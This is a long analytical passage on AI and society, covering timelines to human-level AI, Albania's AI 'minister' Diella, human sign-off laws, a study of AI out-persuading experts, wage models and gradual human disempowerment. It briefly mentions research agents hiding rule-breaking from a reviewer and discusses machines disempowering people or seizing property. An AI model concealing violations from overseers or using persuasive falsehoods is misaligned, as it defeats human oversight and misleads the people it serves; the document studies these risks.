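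Forecasts of when machines will outperform professionals differ by decades, partly because they concern different events. OpenAI's March 2028 date is a target for its own research system. Anthropic's expectation for 2027 concerns the length of tasks and depends on a trend continuing. Neither company predicts that machines will be better than people at every profession by those dates.

The first milestone forecast by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, is an AI system that could replace a leading AI laboratory's entire coding staff. A later one is a system at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Its model estimates when the first will arrive partly by extrapolating METR's time horizons, so errors in the recent measurements affect the estimated dates. Claude writes over 90 per cent of the code at Anthropic, but engineers there still direct and review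 that code, and a system that replaced them would have to do that work too.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and people with good forecasting records, sets a much broader test in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). AI has to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming such AI arrives before 2100, the median expert gave 2050 and the median forecaster gave 2047. The experts' median probability that it arrives before 2100 was 80 per cent. Combining the experts' two medians gives roughly a 40 per cent chance by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5), so quoting the year without the condition overstates the experts' confidence.

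In late 2023, the research group AI Impacts asked 2,778 AI researchers when unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports a 50 per cent chance by 2047. When researchers were asked instead about machines that could take over every occupation, the date was 2116. Both questions included physical work and told respondents to assume that science would continue without a major disruption. Since an occupation is made up of tasks, the answers should have been much closer. The 69-year gap suggests that the researchers had no settled view, and they answered before agents could do much of a laboratory's coding.

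A laboratory could hand over nearly all of its research to AI long before machines meet either survey's definition, because the AI would have to be better than the laboratory's own researchers but not better than lawyers or plumbers.

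## Public office and decisions that a person must make

A government has less freedom than a laboratory to give work to whichever agent does it best, because constitutions and statutes reserve many decisions for people. In September 2025, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, named an AI system called Diella a minister, but it received only the title, without a minister's powers. The more common danger is that a person holds the office and signs the decisions but has little effect on them. Laws that require human sign-off, meaning that a person must make or approve a decision prepared by a machine, are supposed to prevent this.

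### Albania's virtual minister

Diella started in January 2025 as an assistant on e-Albania, the state's website for public services, where it helped people find forms and obtain documents. Its job as a minister was to clean up public procurement, the state's buying of goods and services. Rama promised that procurement would become "100 percent free of corruption", according to McCarthy Tétrault's *Albania makes history with AI cabinet member*.

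The legal basis for Diella's role as a minister was weak. President Bajram Begaj signed individual decrees for 16 ministers but not for Diella, the Bulgarian news site Actualno reported. Diella appears only in the decrees that appointed Rama and his cabinet, which make the prime minister responsible for setting up and running the "virtual minister" but grant Diella nothing. When Diella first addressed parliament, Rama lent it his own speaking time, arguing that the decree made Diella one of his responsibilities (*"Diella" speaks in the Assembly*).

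Under the original plan, Diella would help officials describe what the state needs, set conditions and price limits for bidders, and check that bidders' documents were complete. McCarthy Tétrault, a Canadian law firm, notes that a human procurement expert would review Diella's recommendations at each stage before they became official.

The government still describes most of this as future work. The Media and Information Agency's announcement, *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike*, sets a target of autumn the following year for using AI in procurement. A video message in *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara* credits Diella with more than 3 million interactions and with helping to issue over 160,000 documents on e-Albania. These figures show that people use the assistant, but they are little evidence of how well it would judge a bid to build a road.

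Rama has since announced a second system, Gjoni, for a range of procurement work. *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created* reports that he also promised losing bidders could check every page of the process by hand. This promise is more useful than the one about corruption, because a builder who thinks the system misread her price can prove it only if she can see what the system did. Even a system that worked correctly would not remove corruption if an official wrote the conditions to suit a particular bidder, because it would choose that bidder.

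### The Constitutional Court's ruling

Thirty-nine members of parliament from the opposition Democratic Party asked Albania's Constitutional Court to strike out the parts of the decrees that mention Diella. They argued that the president had created a new ministerial structure without a basis in the constitution and bypassed the rules for appointing ministers. The court rejected their request by a majority on 8 October 2026 and published its reasons on 9 November.

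The majority did not decide the main question. Epoka e Re's *Gjykata Kushtetuese rrëzon kërkesën e PD-së për ‘ministren virtuale’ Diella* (2026) reproduces the court's announcement, which explains why none of the possible grounds for hearing the case applied. The court can review general rules, but the decrees were instructions to one man. It can settle disputes between state bodies over their powers, but the 39 members weren't a party to any such dispute. It can also check whether someone is eligible for a constitutional office, but the court found that no actual office-holder was involved.

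Albania's constitution allows anyone eligible for parliament to become a minister, and only adult citizens are eligible for parliament. A program fails that test, but *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026) quotes the court's reasoning that the eligibility rules don't apply to Diella at all, because it is a program and not a natural person with legal capacity. The rules therefore didn't stop Rama from giving a program the title of minister, because the court treated the title as having no legal effect.

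Two judges, Marsida Xhaferllari and Asim Vokshi, dissented. According to *Zbardhet vendimi për “Diellën”* (2026), they thought a minister must be a natural person who carries political and legal responsibility, and that presenting Diella as a minister was more than a matter of image. The majority is probably right that nobody lost powers to Diella. But the dissenters have a point about the public, since a company told that "the minister" rejected its bid may not realise that it should complain about Rama.

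Other constitutions also restrict office to people without mentioning machines. The American president must be a natural-born citizen who is at least 35. The framers were thinking of foreigners and the young, but their wording excludes software too. Such clauses are weaker than the rules of chess, because a president may consult an AI system about every decision and follow its advice each time, whereas FIDE bans players from consulting an engine.

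### Who answers for Diella

Sali Berisha, the leader of the Democratic Party, asked parliament, "Who will control Diella?" (Arab News' *Experts question Albania’s AI-generated minister*). Legally, Rama does. He once called Diella, half in jest, his daughter and "very loyal to her father" (Tirana Times' *Albania’s AI Minister Diella Sued by Actor Over Image Use*, 2026), which will not reassure opponents who suspect the government of corruption.

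Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* (2026) reports that the court added general principles for AI in public administration. Under these principles, AI can't create, extend or transfer public powers, and responsibility always stays with the body or official that the law gives the power to. The state also needs a clear legal framework, human oversight and a way to suspend a system if someone may have tampered with its data.

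Albania had little of this when Rama appointed Diella. A review of AI and human rights by two Albanian organisations, KShH and SCiDEV (2025), found that the existing instruments offered technical guidance but no clear legal duties, and no mechanism for oversight or for assessing the effect on human rights. The legislature therefore still has to write the rules that the court's principles describe.

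In a separate case, the actor Anila Bisha sued the government in February 2026 over Diella's appearance, arguing that she had lent her face and voice to an assistant on a website and never agreed to play a minister. She asked the administrative court in Tirana to suspend Diella until it ruled.

### What sign-off laws ask of the person

Article 22 of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects, such as the refusal of a loan. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. Where the exception rests on a contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

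The word "solely" weakens the rule, because a bank could avoid it by paying someone to approve every automated decision without reviewing it. The EU's Court of Justice considered a similar problem in December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had calculated a score for how likely a woman was to repay her debts, and a lender then refused her a loan. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied the score and that the lender had made the decision. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

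The court looked at real authority instead of formal authority, in Aghion and Tirole's terms. A loan officer's signature is a weak defence if the score nearly always determines the decision. But the judgment does not specify how often the officer must depart from the score for her part in the decision to count.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, which include many of those used in hiring and in deciding who receives public benefits. Developers must build these systems so that a person can understand their limits, interpret what they produce, override them and stop them. The person overseeing a system should also stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. If a system identifies people remotely by their faces, two people must normally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. These duties were due to start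 in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them.

California's legislature has voted to stop employers from firing people based on software output alone. Under such a rule, a manager has to take part in each dismissal, but her involvement makes little difference unless she considers something besides that output, such as the employee's explanation for being late.

### Whether officials still use their judgement

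In three experiments in the Netherlands, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc found that people followed advice no more readily when told it came from an algorithm than when told it came from a human expert. The participants, who in the last experiment were 1,345 civil servants, were making a hypothetical staffing decision.

In the second experiment, the 904 participants were more likely to follow advice that fitted an ethnic stereotype, whether it came from a person or an algorithm. The civil servants in the final experiment did not show this pattern. They took part shortly after a scandal over discriminatory algorithms in the Dutch childcare benefits system, which may have made them more careful. The experiments can't show that the participants judged well, though, since people can also follow a human expert without thinking.

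Researchers in Dane County, Wisconsin, randomly varied whether a judge saw a risk score before deciding on an arrested person's bail in real cases. The score did not significantly improve the accuracy of the judge's decisions, and decisions based on the score alone would have been worse. The judge kept some independence from the score, which was good in this court but might not be if the score were more accurate. The doctors who had GPT-4 also kept their independence, and they scored well below GPT-4 alone.

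As in the pneumonia example, the result depends on whether the person can tell when to overrule the machine. A legislature that requires sign-off for every system assumes that officials have this skill.

In 2022, Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, reviewed 41 policies that require human oversight of government algorithms. He concluded that people are generally unable to provide the oversight these policies require. He also concluded that the policies do harm, because the promise of a human check makes it easier for a government to adopt a faulty system. When the system fails, the blame falls on the official who uses it instead of the people who bought it.

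Before an agency uses an algorithm, Green would require it to explain why an algorithm is suitable for the decision at all and to provide evidence that its officials can oversee it. The public could then review the case. This seems a better test than checking for a signature. A benefits office could cheaply test whether its officials catch planted errors, as an insurer could. One could object that nobody asks for such evidence about the old procedure. If officials working alone make more mistakes than the system would, a strict burden of proof keeps the worse method in place. The agency should therefore have to test both methods.

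### Appeal and responsibility

Defenders of human review can reply that it serves purposes besides accuracy. A person who loses her benefits wants someone to listen and give a reason, and someone to be answerable if the reason is bad. Discussing Diella in Arab News, the philosopher and AI researcher Ganascia similarly argues that a politician takes responsibility for a decision, whereas people who believe a machine is perfect will think they can't go against it.

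This reply is strongest for appeals. Suppose a system rejects 1,000 applications, 50 of them wrongly, and an official has 1,000 minutes to review the rejections. She can give each file one minute, which is barely enough to read it. Or she can wait for appeals and give ten minutes each to 100 people, who can bring facts that the file lacks. If 30 of the 50 wrongly rejected applicants appeal, she could correct up to 30 mistakes, even if she is no better than the machine at judging a file. The other 20 get no review, and they may well include the people least able to write an appeal. An agency that relies on appeals therefore has to tell people how to make one and give the official the power to change the result.

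The argument about responsibility is weaker when the person responsible has no control. Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist, calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. If a procurement officer has to approve 200 of Diella's recommendations a day, holding the officer responsible for the bad ones protects the government more than it protects the bidders.

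The Albanian court's principle doesn't fully prevent this, because the official who holds the legal power may be the same overloaded officer. Holding people responsible does more good when it includes whoever chose the system and can switch it off. In Albania that is Rama, whom voters can remove.

### AI that out-argues experts

Even an official with enough time and real power to refuse can be talked into something. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments that compared how well AI systems and human experts persuade people, covering 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people.

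In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted with a persuader for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers did not tell them whether the persuader was a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. The AI persuaders were leading models from several companies, instructed to persuade by giving information.

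The human persuaders had an incentive to try, since the best could win £1,000. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the proposals themselves and spent about eight paid hours preparing. The canvassers worked for a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers. The table shows each group's effect on agreement, compared with the control group, and how much larger the AI systems' effect was.

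| Human persuaders | Number | Effect on agreement (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

Coaching helped the debaters only a little. Forty-three of them returned to practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. The AI's lead over the debaters, measured using AI conversations from the same experiment, shrank from 6.0 points before coaching to 4.1 after. Across the first two experiments, no individual's estimated effect was higher than the AI's average.

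The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. A debater wrote about 54 words per message and took a minute and a half, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers held the AI to roughly a debater's length and speed, its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared (0.0 points, 95 per cent confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6).

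Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and participants could hardly tell which persuaders were making things up. This is worrying for oversight, because a reviewer may feel well informed by a machine's explanation even when it is false.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers, whose firm had raised money for the charity for years, increased the average gift by 6.6 pence over the control group, while Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21.3 pence. So the AI could also change what people did, at least when little money was at stake.

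When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, typically ten months after the conversation, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. Neither the canvassers nor the AI had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

The results don't transfer directly to ministers or judges. The participants were volunteers in paid online surveys, with no duty to check anything. They were strangers to the persuaders, whereas an official may trust an adviser she has known for years. Nobody compared the AI with people arguing face to face, and the chat system stopped human persuaders from pasting in prepared text. The AI had instructions to persuade. A government would presumably not give such instructions to a system that scores bids, but a company bidding for the contract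 might well use an AI that had them.

An official whose opinion has shifted could sign a contract before the effect fades, even if it lasts only an afternoon. Officials who work with an AI system also talk to it every day, and Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether repeated conversations would sustain or strengthen the effect.

The experiment with the slower AI suggests that a ministry could limit a machine's recommendation to a page, with the sources for each claim, much as many courts already limit the length of written arguments. This would give the official time to check the claims, though it would also remove some true and useful ones. Eligibility rules don't help, because an AI system can persuade an official without holding office itself.

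## What economic competition would do to human work and ownership

Even if one country's constitution reserves ministers' posts for people, another country could govern with machines and grow faster. Some philosophers and economists think such competition will matter more in the long run than any institution's rules. They argue mostly from theory, because no economy has yet run on AI labour. They suggest that people could lose almost all their wages without becoming poor, but only if they own assets and can keep them.

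### Competition and the traits people value

In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that evolution need not lead to better forms of life, because it spreads whatever copies itself fastest. People may enjoy music and jokes partly because these once helped their ancestors find mates and allies, but nothing guarantees that such pleasures will remain an advantage.

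Bostrom describes two ways economic competition could go wrong once minds can run on computers. In one, digital minds replace parts of their own thinking with standard modules that work better, until nobody conscious is left, although the economy still produces ever more sophisticated things. In the other, the minds stay conscious, but those that work all the time crowd out those that take time off.

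A small difference in growth rates is enough to end a group's economic dominance. Suppose agents who spend some of their income on concerts and holidays own 99 per cent of the world's wealth, and this spending limits their wealth's growth to 3 per cent a year. Their rivals own the rest, reinvest everything and grow by 5 per cent. After about 240 years, each group owns half. The first group is no longer dominant, but it still lives comfortably because it is about 1,200 times as rich as when it started. Bostrom also distinguishes losing a share of total wealth from losing wealth in absolute terms.

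His remedy is a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making authority at the highest level. One country could tax relentless agents and subsidise the others, but it would then fall behind countries that didn't. Only an order with no outside competitors could keep up such a policy indefinitely. The singleton could be a democratic world government, or even a shared moral code, provided something enforced it.

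The argument depends on the difference in growth lasting for centuries. Agents who value concerts could save as much as their rivals now and spend on concerts later, and traits such as curiosity and trustworthiness may make them more productive. AI agents also don't yet copy themselves. Developers and customers choose which ones to copy, so selection favours whatever buyers want. That gives people some control, but buyers also compete with each other, and a shop owner who kept an agent as lenient as Luna might lose business to one who didn't.

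Suppressing competition everywhere may also be worse than the competition itself, because an authority strong enough to do it could impose bad values permanently, with no rival left to show that anything else worked better. Cooperation among the few countries that can make advanced chips would be less dangerous but easier to evade.

### Hanson's copied workers

In *The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson describes a competitive economy without that kind of coordination. He assumes that engineers can scan a human brain and run a working copy, called an em, on a computer, and then applies standard economics, usually with competitive markets and little regulation. He thinks strong global regulation of copying could prevent this outcome but would need surveillance that is hard to manage.

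An em has the memories and skills of the person scanned, so a firm that needs a thousand more lawyers can copy one it likes. In Gizmodo's *What life will be like when digital brains outnumber humans*, Hanson says the wage for each job must fall to the cost of the hardware, plus a share of the training cost, plus whatever it takes to get two productive ems to compete for the work. If it costs $1 million to train one em and the firm makes 100,000 copies, training adds only $10 per copy. A human surgeon has to recover the full cost of her training in a single career.

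Hanson expects that once roughly a thousand people have been scanned, almost all wages will fall to within about four times the cost of running an em. Biological people could not live on that and would earn no wages. But the economy might double every few weeks, so people who owned part of it would get rich quickly even as their share of total wealth fell. The economist Bryan Caplan, who disagrees with much of Hanson's book, accepts this part. He writes in Bet On It's *What the Future Holds* that people would still consume well above subsistence because they would own much more than their own labour.

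Caplan argues in Econlib (2016) that Hanson portrays ems as too much like ordinary people. Employers would choose which few people to copy, and they might prefer humble workaholics with hardly any personal life. If so, the em economy would come close to Bostrom's world of minds that never stop working.

Hanson also expected other kinds of AI to be less than halfway to human abilities when ems arrived. The order now looks wrong, since AI agents write most of Anthropic's code and nobody has emulated a human brain. His argument about wages does not depend on that order, because it requires only a capable worker that is cheap to copy. His predictions about how ems would treat people are less secure, because they rely partly on ems having human minds.

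### Comparative advantage and its limit

A common reply to such forecasts is that people will always have work because of comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything. Suppose an insurer's AI agent can settle 20 claims or answer 8 complaints in an hour, while a human handler can settle 2 claims or answer 2 complaints. If the insurer has only one agent, the handler should answer complaints. Each hour she does so saves the agent 15 minutes, in which it can settle 5 claims, while she could settle only 2 in that hour herself.

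The example assumes that the agent's time is limited. If the insurer can rent as many agents as it likes at $2 an hour, it can have those two complaints answered for 50 cents. It will not pay the handler more than that for an hour of the same work. In general, if an agent costs *c* an hour and produces *r* times as much as a person, the most a person can earn for the task is

*c*/*r* = $2/4 = $0.50.

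Comparative advantage still holds at a wage of 50 cents, but it guarantees only that some trade is worthwhile, not that the handler can live on the wage. If a better agent produces 40 times as much as the handler at the same price, the cap on the handler's wage falls to 5 cents.

A shortage of computing power raises the most that employers will pay people for work AI agents can also do. If there aren't enough chips or power stations for every use, companies will bid against each other for agents. Suppose an agent does four times as much work per hour as a person, and drug companies are willing to pay $400 an hour for one. An insurer then has to pay $400 as well, so it would rather hire a person for anything up to $100 an hour. But high prices also give chip makers a reason to build more chips, so the shortage protects wages only until supply catches up.

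A shortage of land or energy would help people less, because it would raise the cost of food and housing as well as the cost of running agents. People with enough land and equipment could ignore the agents and keep working for one another, but tenants would have to compete with data centres for space and electricity.

### When wages rise and when they collapse

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) models the whole economy instead of a single task. It defines AGI, artificial general intelligence, as AI that can perform every task people can. In their model, production combines many small tasks of different complexity, and machines take over the simpler ones first. The tasks complement each other, so more of one is of little use without the others. Automation therefore has two opposite effects. It makes the remaining human tasks more valuable, because machines produce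 plenty of everything else, but it also crowds displaced workers into fewer tasks.

With the values Korinek and Suh use, the wage is

*w* = 0.5(1 − Φ)²/[Φ²/*K* + (1 − Φ)²]²,

where Φ is the share of tasks that machines can do and *K* is the amount of capital per worker, such as computers and factories. This holds while Φ is below *K*/(*K* + 1). Beyond that point there are too many workers for the remaining tasks, so some must do work that machines can also do. The wage then falls to 0.5, which is what a unit of capital earns.

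The model starts with machines able to do 60.8 per cent of tasks and a capital stock of 4.6, which gives a wage of 1.40. If machines become able to do 82 per cent of tasks and capital doesn't grow, the wage drops to about 0.51, even though total output rises by 31 per cent. But if capital grows to 20 in the meantime, the wage rises to 3.72. Korinek and Suh call this a race between automation and capital accumulation. When machines can do every task, the wage is 0.5 however much capital there is.

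They simulate four scenarios.

| Scenario | Tasks that only people can do | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Fall by about 1 per cent a year but never run out | Rise, with output growing about 2 per cent a year |
| Baseline AGI | None after 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before full automation |
| Aggressive AGI | None after 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Fall sharply, but many hard tasks remain | Collapse, then start recovering around year 9 |

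Wages can therefore collapse while people are still needed for some tasks, and they can recover if enough hard tasks remain. If harder tasks never run out, then under the model's values wages keep growing as long as machines take over less than 18 per cent of the remaining tasks each year, and they grow fastest at 9 per cent. Automation slower than that would hold wages back because it would use less of the available capital.

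These exact percentages don't mean much for a real economy. In the model, output grows by 18 per cent a year after wages collapse, far faster than any large economy has grown for long. Korinek and Suh also assume the speed of automation instead of predicting it. When they let workers' skills differ, a shrinking group of top workers could earn ever more while most people's wages fell to the machines' level.

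Korinek and Suh's optimistic scenario also depends on capital being able to grow without limit. If a fixed resource such as minerals accounts for a tenth of production, wages in the business-as-usual scenario peak after about 10 years and collapse after 25. The fixed resource makes each additional machine less productive, so people eventually invest too little for capital to keep ahead of automation. Machines that speed up invention could push wages up again, because better technology makes all work more productive. Korinek and Suh expect both effects but don't combine them in one model.

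Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* makes a similar argument with a simpler formula, in which wages are proportional to

*A* × *K*^*b* × *L*^(*a* − 1),

where *A* is technology, *K* is capital and *L* is the supply of labour, including AI workers. If *a* is 0.6 and *b* is 0.3, with land accounting for the remaining 0.1, doubling both labour and capital multiplies wages by 2^(−0.1), or about 0.93. Ten such doublings would halve wages unless technology improved. Epoch AI's essay expects technological progress to slow eventually, leaving land and energy as the main limits. Its author guesses that there is a one in three chance of wages falling below subsistence within 20 years, and two in three within 100.

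These odds are a judgement, because the formula doesn't predict how fast technology will improve. But both models show why past experience is weak evidence. Earlier machines replaced people at some tasks and left them many others, so capital had time to catch up. The forecasts of collapse are about machines that can do nearly all tasks.

### Jobs for which customers want a person

The wage cap doesn't apply when customers want a person to do the work, because a machine can't supply that. Korinek and Suh use the term "nostalgic jobs" for jobs that society reserves for humans even though machines could do them, and give priests, judges and lawmakers as examples. If there are enough of these jobs, labour stays scarce and wages can keep growing after full automation becomes possible.

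Customers' preferences protect a priest's job better than a judge's. A congregation may want someone who shares its faith and has known grief, and nobody outside the church loses by that choice. A defendant mainly wants a fair trial, and Korinek and Suh point out that leaving decisions to error-prone people could become untenable if machines were demonstrably fairer judges. They also suggest that robots might become so lifelike that customers couldn't tell them from people. A licence could help customers confirm that a worker is human, much as FIDE's searches help chess audiences trust that players are unaided.

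A government could also keep jobs for humans to raise wages, whatever customers prefer. In a version of the baseline AGI scenario, Korinek and Suh let a planner slow automation to maximise wage growth. The planner has no reason to intervene until year 14. After that, wages keep growing instead of collapsing, but the economy loses a growing share of its potential output, eventually almost all of it. Taxing some of that output and giving it to workers would sacrifice much less output, if the government could collect the tax.

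Demand for human work also depends on customers having money. Suppose people receive an average of $200,000 a year from property and spend 5 per cent of it on services from other people. If half the population works, the average worker earns $20,000 a year from providing them. If machines and a few thousand families own almost everything, far fewer people can pay for weddings, restaurants and piano lessons.

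### Whether machines would respect property

If people are to live on what they own, someone has to enforce their ownership against more capable agents. Hanson thinks the agents themselves would want this. *Prefer Law to Values*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, compares the situation to choosing a country to retire to. A pensioner with few skills to offer needs the locals to obey laws that protect her savings, but doesn't need them to share her values. Hanson argues that people's property could be safe for a long time if machines used the same law to keep peace among themselves. He notes in his book that we rarely kill retirees or steal from them.

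Retirees are a less reassuring precedent than they seem, because they vote, have children who care about them, and live among workers who expect to retire one day. Machines would have none of these reasons to protect people. Laws can also target one group of owners without disturbing everyone else's property. In 2022 Western governments froze about $300 billion of Russia's central bank reserves, and other investors kept using the same markets.

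According to *Might law save us from uncaring AI*, Hanson's argument depends on a group's ability to restrain any member who attacks the weak, which lasts only while the agents who hold most of the power remain committed to restraint. That commitment might survive a change of members if it comes from the institution itself, but machines may lack it if it comes from empathy or conformity. Ems would probably inherit such traits from the people they were copied from, but AI agents might not have them.

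People could also lose their property without anyone breaking the law. *How much of their original capital did the French nobility retain* describes a hypothetical in which some nobles made the kingdom's laws and finances so complicated that other nobles lost out "by due process rather than violence". A pensioner who signs a contract she can't understand is in a similar position, and machines that can out-argue elite debaters would be good at persuading her to sign.

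Hanson advises mixing human and em (emulated human mind) institutions. This would help, because if a bank held humans' and ems' savings in the same fund, raiding the fund would hurt both groups. But a court could still cancel the humans' accounts and leave the ems' accounts intact.

AI systems would have more reason to support property law if it protected them too. Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that current law will probably trap people and AI systems in a prisoner's dilemma. Each side does best by disempowering or destroying the other, whatever the other does, even though conflict would harm both. They propose letting AI systems own property, make contracts and bring lawsuits, so that these systems gain more from peace.

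The size of that gain depends partly on what people can offer. If an hour of human work is worth 50 cents to a machine, the prospect of losing that work gives it little reason to keep the peace. People's land and companies would be worth much more, but a machine that expected to win a conflict could take them. Property rights for AI would therefore work best early on, while people still do valuable work and can defend themselves.

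One alternative is to build machines that care about people. *How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are* argues that this would be far better for people than trading with machines that don't. Hanson doubts that anyone could guarantee the values of every later generation of machines, and *Chalmers Reply #2* on Overcoming Bias argues that enforceable contracts would be easier and safer. But his proposal still needs machines that want to uphold the law, because someone has to enforce the contracts.

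### Whether owners would stay in control

Even secure property rights might not keep people in charge. In *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, Beren Millidge (2024) compares humanity to the European aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution. Aristocrats controlled politics and owned most of the capital, which was mainly land, yet they lost their dominance within one or two centuries. Millidge thinks human owners would decline for similar reasons, even without violence.

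The most valuable capital in an AI economy might be something that hardly exists today, just as factories became more valuable than farmland. Today's owners could try to protect themselves by investing in everything, but much of the growth would come from new businesses that outsiders can't easily buy into. Owners also can't capture all the value their capital creates. A landlord used to renting to farmers had little idea what a factory on the same field would earn, so the industrialist kept much of the profit.

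Small losses of ownership would add up. Millidge supposes that 1 per cent of the value goes to AI newcomers in each round of growth. If the original owners keep 99 per cent of their share each time, that share halves after 69 rounds, and faster growth makes the rounds shorter. This calculation assumes that people regain none of what they lose. If machines also lost half a per cent of their share to people in each round, through taxes or purchases from human-owned firms, the human share would settle at one third instead of falling towards zero.

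The outcome also depends on who receives the 1 per cent. The decline Millidge describes requires machines that can keep what they earn, which current law doesn't allow. Companies without human shareholders, which Milei favours, could give machines a way around this. Delaware's draft would block the most direct route by requiring an owner. Salib and Goldstein's proposal would open that route, so a law that gave AI systems more reason to remain peaceful could also let them outgrow people economically.

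Millidge's point about managers holds even if AI owns no property. Shareholders already know much less about a company than the people who run it, and an investor with shares in a thousand companies has little reason to study any of them. If AI agents ran the companies, human owners would find it even harder to tell whether a decision served their interests, and could lose real authority long before losing their shares.

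Those who think ownership would preserve human influence reply that machines differ from the industrialists who overtook the aristocracy. Paul Christiano's *Machine intelligence and capital* argues that owners can control machines in ways employers can't control workers, so wealth might keep its influence better than it has in the past. A reader's reply to *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* on the forum LessWrong argues that if AI agents were reliably loyal, the comparable aristocrat with a tenth of the capital would also have had a tenth of the industrialists and workers devoted to enriching him. He would have had little trouble with disloyal managers or missed opportunities.

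Both sides can accept this, because they disagree mainly about whether developers will manage to build loyal agents. Today's agents provide mixed evidence. Luna carelessly gave away its owner's money, and some of Chen and colleagues' research agents hid rule-breaking from a reviewer, but none of them was trying to accumulate its own wealth. Millidge thinks there is little commercial reason to build agents with independent long-term goals, and he would prevent populations of AI agents from copying and supporting themselves. Another reader replied that an employee who can pursue long-term goals is more valuable than one who can't. Laboratories want agents that can work longer without help, but an agent can spend weeks on an owner's project without having goals of its own.

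The history of the aristocracy is also less one-sided than Millidge suggests. Readers pointed out that the heirs of European nobles are still rich on average, while others replied that this counts only the families that survived revolution and land reform. Both points fit Millidge's forecast that people's share of wealth will shrink, though most people may live better than anyone does today. Ownership could therefore keep people comfortable even if they lost control.

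Income from capital protects only people who own assets. At a return of 5 per cent, a worker would need $800,000 of assets to replace a wage of $40,000. This problem does not appear in Korinek and Suh's main model because its typical household owns all the capital as well as supplying the labour, so the household gets richer on average when wages collapse. Wealth may also become more concentrated. Philip Trammell's *Capital in the 22nd Century* draws on the economist Thomas Piketty's finding that the largest American university endowments earned the highest returns, partly because they could hire better managers. Such differences in returns matter more when capital earns most of an economy's income.

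In *Controlling the capital after AGI*, Trammell and Ho (2026) consider ways to redistribute the gains from AI to people who had saved little before their jobs disappeared. Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* quotes a hopeful scenario that resembles a much richer and more unequal Norway, with AI in place of oil. Norway's citizens benefit from oil because their state taxes it and invests the proceeds for them. Giving every citizen a share in AI companies before wages fell would be safer than promising to tax the owners afterwards, when workers could no longer pressure them by striking.

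## Whether people keep influence when institutions no longer need them

A strike works because the employer needs the workers. Governments also need people, as taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and this has been one reason to treat them well. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that once machines can fill these roles, people could gradually lose influence without any machine seizing power. The first steps of the argument have good support, but the last ones are conjecture. It seems more likely that a small group of people will end up with the influence than that everyone will lose it, although most people might not notice much difference between the two outcomes.

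### How being needed protects people

People influence institutions deliberately by voting, striking or boycotting companies. They also have influence without trying, because a firm that depends on human workers and customers can't do well for long if most of them are starving. Kulveit and colleagues think this unintended influence matters more. It is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society without it.

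In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy, and most consumers have money to spend because someone pays them to work. Labour has received about 60 per cent of US GDP for over a century. Even a dictator needs people to staff his police, and they can refuse to fire on a crowd. Culture has always depended on people to pass on ideas, so a movement that killed all its followers would die out.

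The argument moves from these facts to a permanent loss of influence, and the evidence gets thinner along the way.

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Economies, states and cultures have depended on people taking part | Observed |
| This dependence is a main reason why they serve people | Partly observed, but hard to separate from other causes |
| AI replaces most of that participation | Observed for some tasks, conjecture for most |
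| Institutions then serve people less | Conjecture, with oil-funded states as the closest precedent |
| Changes in the economy, the state and culture make each other worse | Observed for single links, conjecture for the whole |
| People lose influence for good, and perhaps their livelihoods | Conjecture |

Slavery is a problem for the claim that being needed protects people. Plantation owners depended on enslaved workers and still treated them terribly. Being needed seems to help only people who can withhold what others need from them, as free workers and taxpayers can to some extent.

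Governments regulate companies and voters choose governments, which may help the economy, the state and culture keep each other in check, but these connections can also spread problems from one to another. Tobacco companies, for example, spent decades using their profits to influence both the law and public attitudes. If AI companies earned most of a country's income, they could fund campaigns against rules that kept people in work, and each rule they defeated would increase their income. Many governments did eventually restrict smoking, but at the time they still depended on smokers as workers and taxpayers.

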